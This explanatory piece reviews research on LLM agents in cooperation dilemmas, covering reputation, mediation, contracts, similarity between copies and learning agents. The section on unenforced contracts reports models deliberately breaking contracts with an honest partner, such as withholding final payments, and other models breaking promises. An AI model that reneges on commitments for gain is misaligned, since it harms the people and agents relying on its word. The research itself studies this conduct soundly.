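Under the reputation mechanism, players get a new partner every round but can see what that partner did in recent games, so a player who defects now may lose the cooperation of later partners. However, the record shows moves without the reasons for them. If Ann defects against Bob because he is a known cheat, her next partner sees a defection and may punish her for it. One version of the mechanism shows only the partner's own games. A fuller version adds the histories of the players the partner met, so that players can tell punishment from cheating.

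A mediator plays for anyone who hands over their move, and follows a plan that everybody knows in advance. A good plan here is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. One player's points are then:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

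Delegating never earns less than the other two options, and it earns the most if the partner delegates too. Delegating would not be this safe if the mediator always cooperated, because the partner could refuse to delegate and exploit the mediator.

A contract sets payments between players based on their actions. Suppose both players sign one that makes any defector give the other player 2 points. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

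| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects on a cooperator gets 3 points from the game but hands 2 of them to the partner. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now earns 1 point more than defecting whatever the partner does, so it is the dominant choice. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect, because defecting gains only 1 point in the original game. When both players cooperate, neither pays.

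The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes went into effect, with ties broken at random. A contract also needed every player's signature.

The researchers proved that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if, in the two that involve repeated play, further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium. For example, a player who expects the others to reject every contract gains nothing by signing. An agent can therefore reason its way to cooperation only if it expects the others to take part.

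### Six models in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and the same trust game and traveler's dilemma as in the study of long memories. Each model was prompted to maximize its own points.

In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20% of the time. These models were told to maximize points, while Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal, so the result doesn't prove that newer models have lost their cooperative default. They may still cooperate by default but defect when a user asks them to maximize points.

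The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7.2% |
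| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 58.7% |
| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32.1% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 22.7% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69.5% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80.1% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages equal the cooperation rate. In the trust game, they make the agents look more cooperative, because once the first player invests, the pair earns 20 points in total whether the second player shares them or keeps them all. The 89% under repetition therefore measures only how often the first player invested.

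Contracts did best overall, and their advantage was largest in the public goods game, where players otherwise can't punish one free-rider without hurting everyone. Mediation came second, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still randomized to "stay unpredictable".

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record at all. Fuller records, which should work better in theory, lowered cooperation further. Cooperation also fell when further rounds were more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter records, it was 54% when the chance of another round was 70%, and 32% when that chance was 90%. A selfish agent that calculated correctly would have more reason to protect its reputation in the longer game,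 so the models were not solving the game when they responded to reputations.

Contracts can leave a player worse off, because they can move points between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude probably lost points by agreeing to unfavorable payments, although its results varied greatly between runs.

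The researchers then simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. It started with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the players' gain from cooperation fell from 7.2% to 2.1%. It rose to 99.2% with repetition, 99.9% with contracts and 100% with mediation. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation. The models did not learn during the run. The gains rose because models that used the mechanisms badly became rare, and the rest cooperated with each other.

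### When nobody enforces the contract

The benchmark enforced its contracts automatically, so no player could sign one and then refuse to pay. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed this guarantee in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. They had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play the customer or the supplier in an eleven-week catering deal, with payments in some weeks and deliveries in others. They told the models to maximize utility and paired each with a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it.

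The models broke their contracts with this cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing as a customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. It averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a customer program that honoured the contract. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts, sometimes because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

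The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficult terms don't explain these breaches. Judging by the models' written reasoning, about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' were deliberate. The models treated the final payment as what it is, a one-shot dilemma at the end of a longer relationship.

Adding a ban on unprovoked breaches to the prompt, or a description of incentives such as repeat business, reduced these breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the models also earned less. With both additions, customers' scores fell towards the honest program's score, and suppliers' scores fell well below it.

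*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) directly compares promises with enforced agreements. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each started with mostly one colour and often needed the other's chips, so they could promise to give up chips for each other's later moves. Six models, most of them now old, failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. These figures include cases where the player had run out of chips.

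When a program carried out the agreed payments, the pairs' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmed contract, and only 46% with a contract in ordinary language that a separate model interpreted and enforced at every move.

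Wyse and colleagues trace this failure to what the contracts left out. Under both kinds of contract, players covered about 1.3 squares for each other on average, but each needed two. They had to arrange the rest as they went along, and pairs with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many extra deals as pairs with programmed ones. When they refused a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time. A contract can therefore discourage voluntary help that it doesn't cover.

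### When the partner is a copy

Two copies of one model may cooperate without any outside authority, because each can expect the other to decide as it does. If an agent faces the same choice as a perfect copy of itself, the two will probably either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that treats its own decision as evidence about its partner's, an approach called evidential decision theory, should then cooperate.

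The argument also works for partners who are similar but not identical. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating earns 2*s* points on average and defecting always earns 1, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 50%. The threshold stays the same if the partner sometimes cooperates independently. In general, if cooperating has a cost *c* and gives the partner a benefit *b*, cooperation is better when *s* > *c*/*b*.

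*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each model was told that its partner's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100%. Six of the models defected at 0%, cooperated more as similarity rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. When the benefit of cooperation was raised so that the similarity threshold for cooperating fell to 20% or less, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. With its reasoning effort set high, Gemini switched abruptly from defection to cooperation, as the threshold formula predicts, so careful calculation produced cooperation in this setting.

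Of the other three models, GPT-4o randomized at every similarity level and GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of trials) and never at 100%. In one trial at 80%, it assumed that a partner who didn't match its choice would do the opposite, which made cooperation worth 1.6 points and defection 1.4. On that assumption, cooperation is worth more than defection when similarity is above 75%. At 100%, however, it wrote that both players would recognize defection as dominant and choose it.

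Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against a perfect copy, because it holds that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. The copy chooses separately, and the agent cannot change that choice. Defecting therefore earns 1 point more whatever the copy does, however strongly the two choices are correlated. Defenders of evidential reasoning can reply that agents who follow this advice predictably get 1 point when they meet their copies, while agents who reject it get 2. Causal theorists can accept this and still deny that any single agent would have gained by choosing differently.

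The researchers don't claim to settle that dispute, but their results suggest a practical risk that a partner could exploit some models by claiming to resemble them. Evidence of similarity should count only if it concerns how the partner will play this game. Yet models cooperated at about the same rates whether the similarity score supposedly came from tests of moral judgement, personality or scientific knowledge. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores based on random coin tosses and die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized that those scores were meaningless, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated in about a quarter of trials and Gemma in about two-thirds.

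Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude never cooperated. Cooperation was also harder in larger groups. If two partners each independently match the agent half the time, both match it only a quarter of the time. In a three-player public goods game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time at any level of similarity.

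The researchers also measured how similar five of the models were and told them the scores. The average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on the measure. It was about 1.7 points when the scores were based on agreement on questions about morals or personality, but only 1.02, barely above mutual defection, when they were based on agreement on a very difficult exam. When models read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the average was 1.62 points even for the exam. Their similarity ratings for the exam were far higher than the actual agreement between their answers.

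### Agents that learn to value the future

Agents can also learn to cooperate by trial and error. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied simple reinforcement learners, including some that use the same kind of Q-learning as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs. A discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much a learner values the future, so that a point in the next round counts as γ points now. As before, an agent that cooperates gives up *c* points and its partner gains *b*.

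In single-round games, defection is the only choice that stays best once the learners have accurate scores for both actions. They can still keep cooperating most of the time out of habit if they start out optimistic about cooperation and rarely try defecting. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, this can last as long as they pick moves at random less than half the time.

Other settings can make cooperation the better choice even for learners with accurate scores. The table gives the conditions Geng and colleagues derived. The last column uses a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, which drops to 2 when a shared environment deteriorates.

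| Setting | Rule that learners can sustain | Condition | Minimum γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner | Permanent retaliation | γ > *c*/*b* | 0.25 |
| Same partner | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*) | 0.33 |
| New partners, reputations visible half the time | Cooperate with partners in good standing | γ/2 > *c*/*b* | 0.5 |
| Shared environment that any defection degrades | Always cooperate | γ > *c*/(healthy *b* − degraded *b*) | 0.5 |

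Permanent retaliation is fragile, because one random move can end cooperation for good. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from such moves and proved more robust in simulations. But in *CoopEval*, where cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, it would be stable only with a γ above 1, which would mean valuing later points more than immediate ones. Tit-for-tat is not stable at all, because a learner facing it will learn to cooperate unconditionally if it values the future enough and to defect unconditionally otherwise.

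Learners that share an environment can cooperate without recognizing their partners or knowing the partners' past. Mutual cooperation keeps the environment healthy or restores it, and each learner cooperates to protect its own later payoffs. The outcome looks the same as an unconditional cooperative default, although selfish learning produced it.

These results come from small programs in which the researchers set γ directly. Developers cannot do this with a language model, although fine-tuning Mistral-7B on forward-looking explanations had a comparable effect.

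### Rivals or complements?

Mechanisms for cooperation depend on conditions that many real dealings lack. A contract needs someone to enforce it and a form of payment that both sides value. A mediator needs the trust of everyone involved and the power to act for them. Reputation requires accurate shared records, and repetition requires that partners recognize each other. An agent that haggles once with an unknown seller's agent on an open network may have none of these. A cooperative default works there without any setup, but it also makes the agent easy for the seller's agent to exploit.

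Where a mechanism exists, it can protect a cooperative default. Under the contract that takes 2 points from a defector, a player who always cooperates earns 2 points even when the other player defects. Enforcement thus replaces the retaliation that protects cooperators in repeated games, and it makes even unconditional cooperation safe.

Mechanisms can also make a habit of cooperating worth keeping. Suppose that 90% of an agent's dealings fall under such a contract and the rest are unprotected one-time meetings. Cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting under the contract and 1 point less without it. An agent that checks every time and defects when unprotected gains an average of 0.1 points per dealing over one that always cooperates, so checking isn't worthwhile if it uses up more than 0.1 points each time. This is Bear and Rand's argument with contracts in place of future rounds. If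 contracts covered less than half of the dealings, a habit of defecting would earn more than a habit of cooperating.

A cooperative default also helps the mechanism work. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so some agent has to propose the contract, sign it or make the first cooperative move. In *CoopEval*'s repeated public goods game and traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Qwen often defected in the opening round, even though further rounds were likely enough to support cooperation. They would have started better with a default of cooperating first.

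In dilemmas with no added mechanism, selection for payoff drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. A cooperative default may therefore not last in markets where users switch to whichever agent earns more and no mechanism protects generous agents. Players with ordinary-language contracts also became less willing to make further deals, so a badly designed mechanism can weaken cooperation in matters it doesn't cover.

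The honest program in the catering game keeps its contract by default, without calculating whether breaking it would earn more points, and stops once the other side breaks it. As a supplier facing a customer who never paid, the program lost nothing, because the first payment was due before the first delivery. Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 points on average in the same position before it stopped buying ingredients. With an honest customer, the program earned 49 points and Claude earned 54. The 5-point difference is roughly what a supplier gives up by keeping its word when nobody can enforce the contract.
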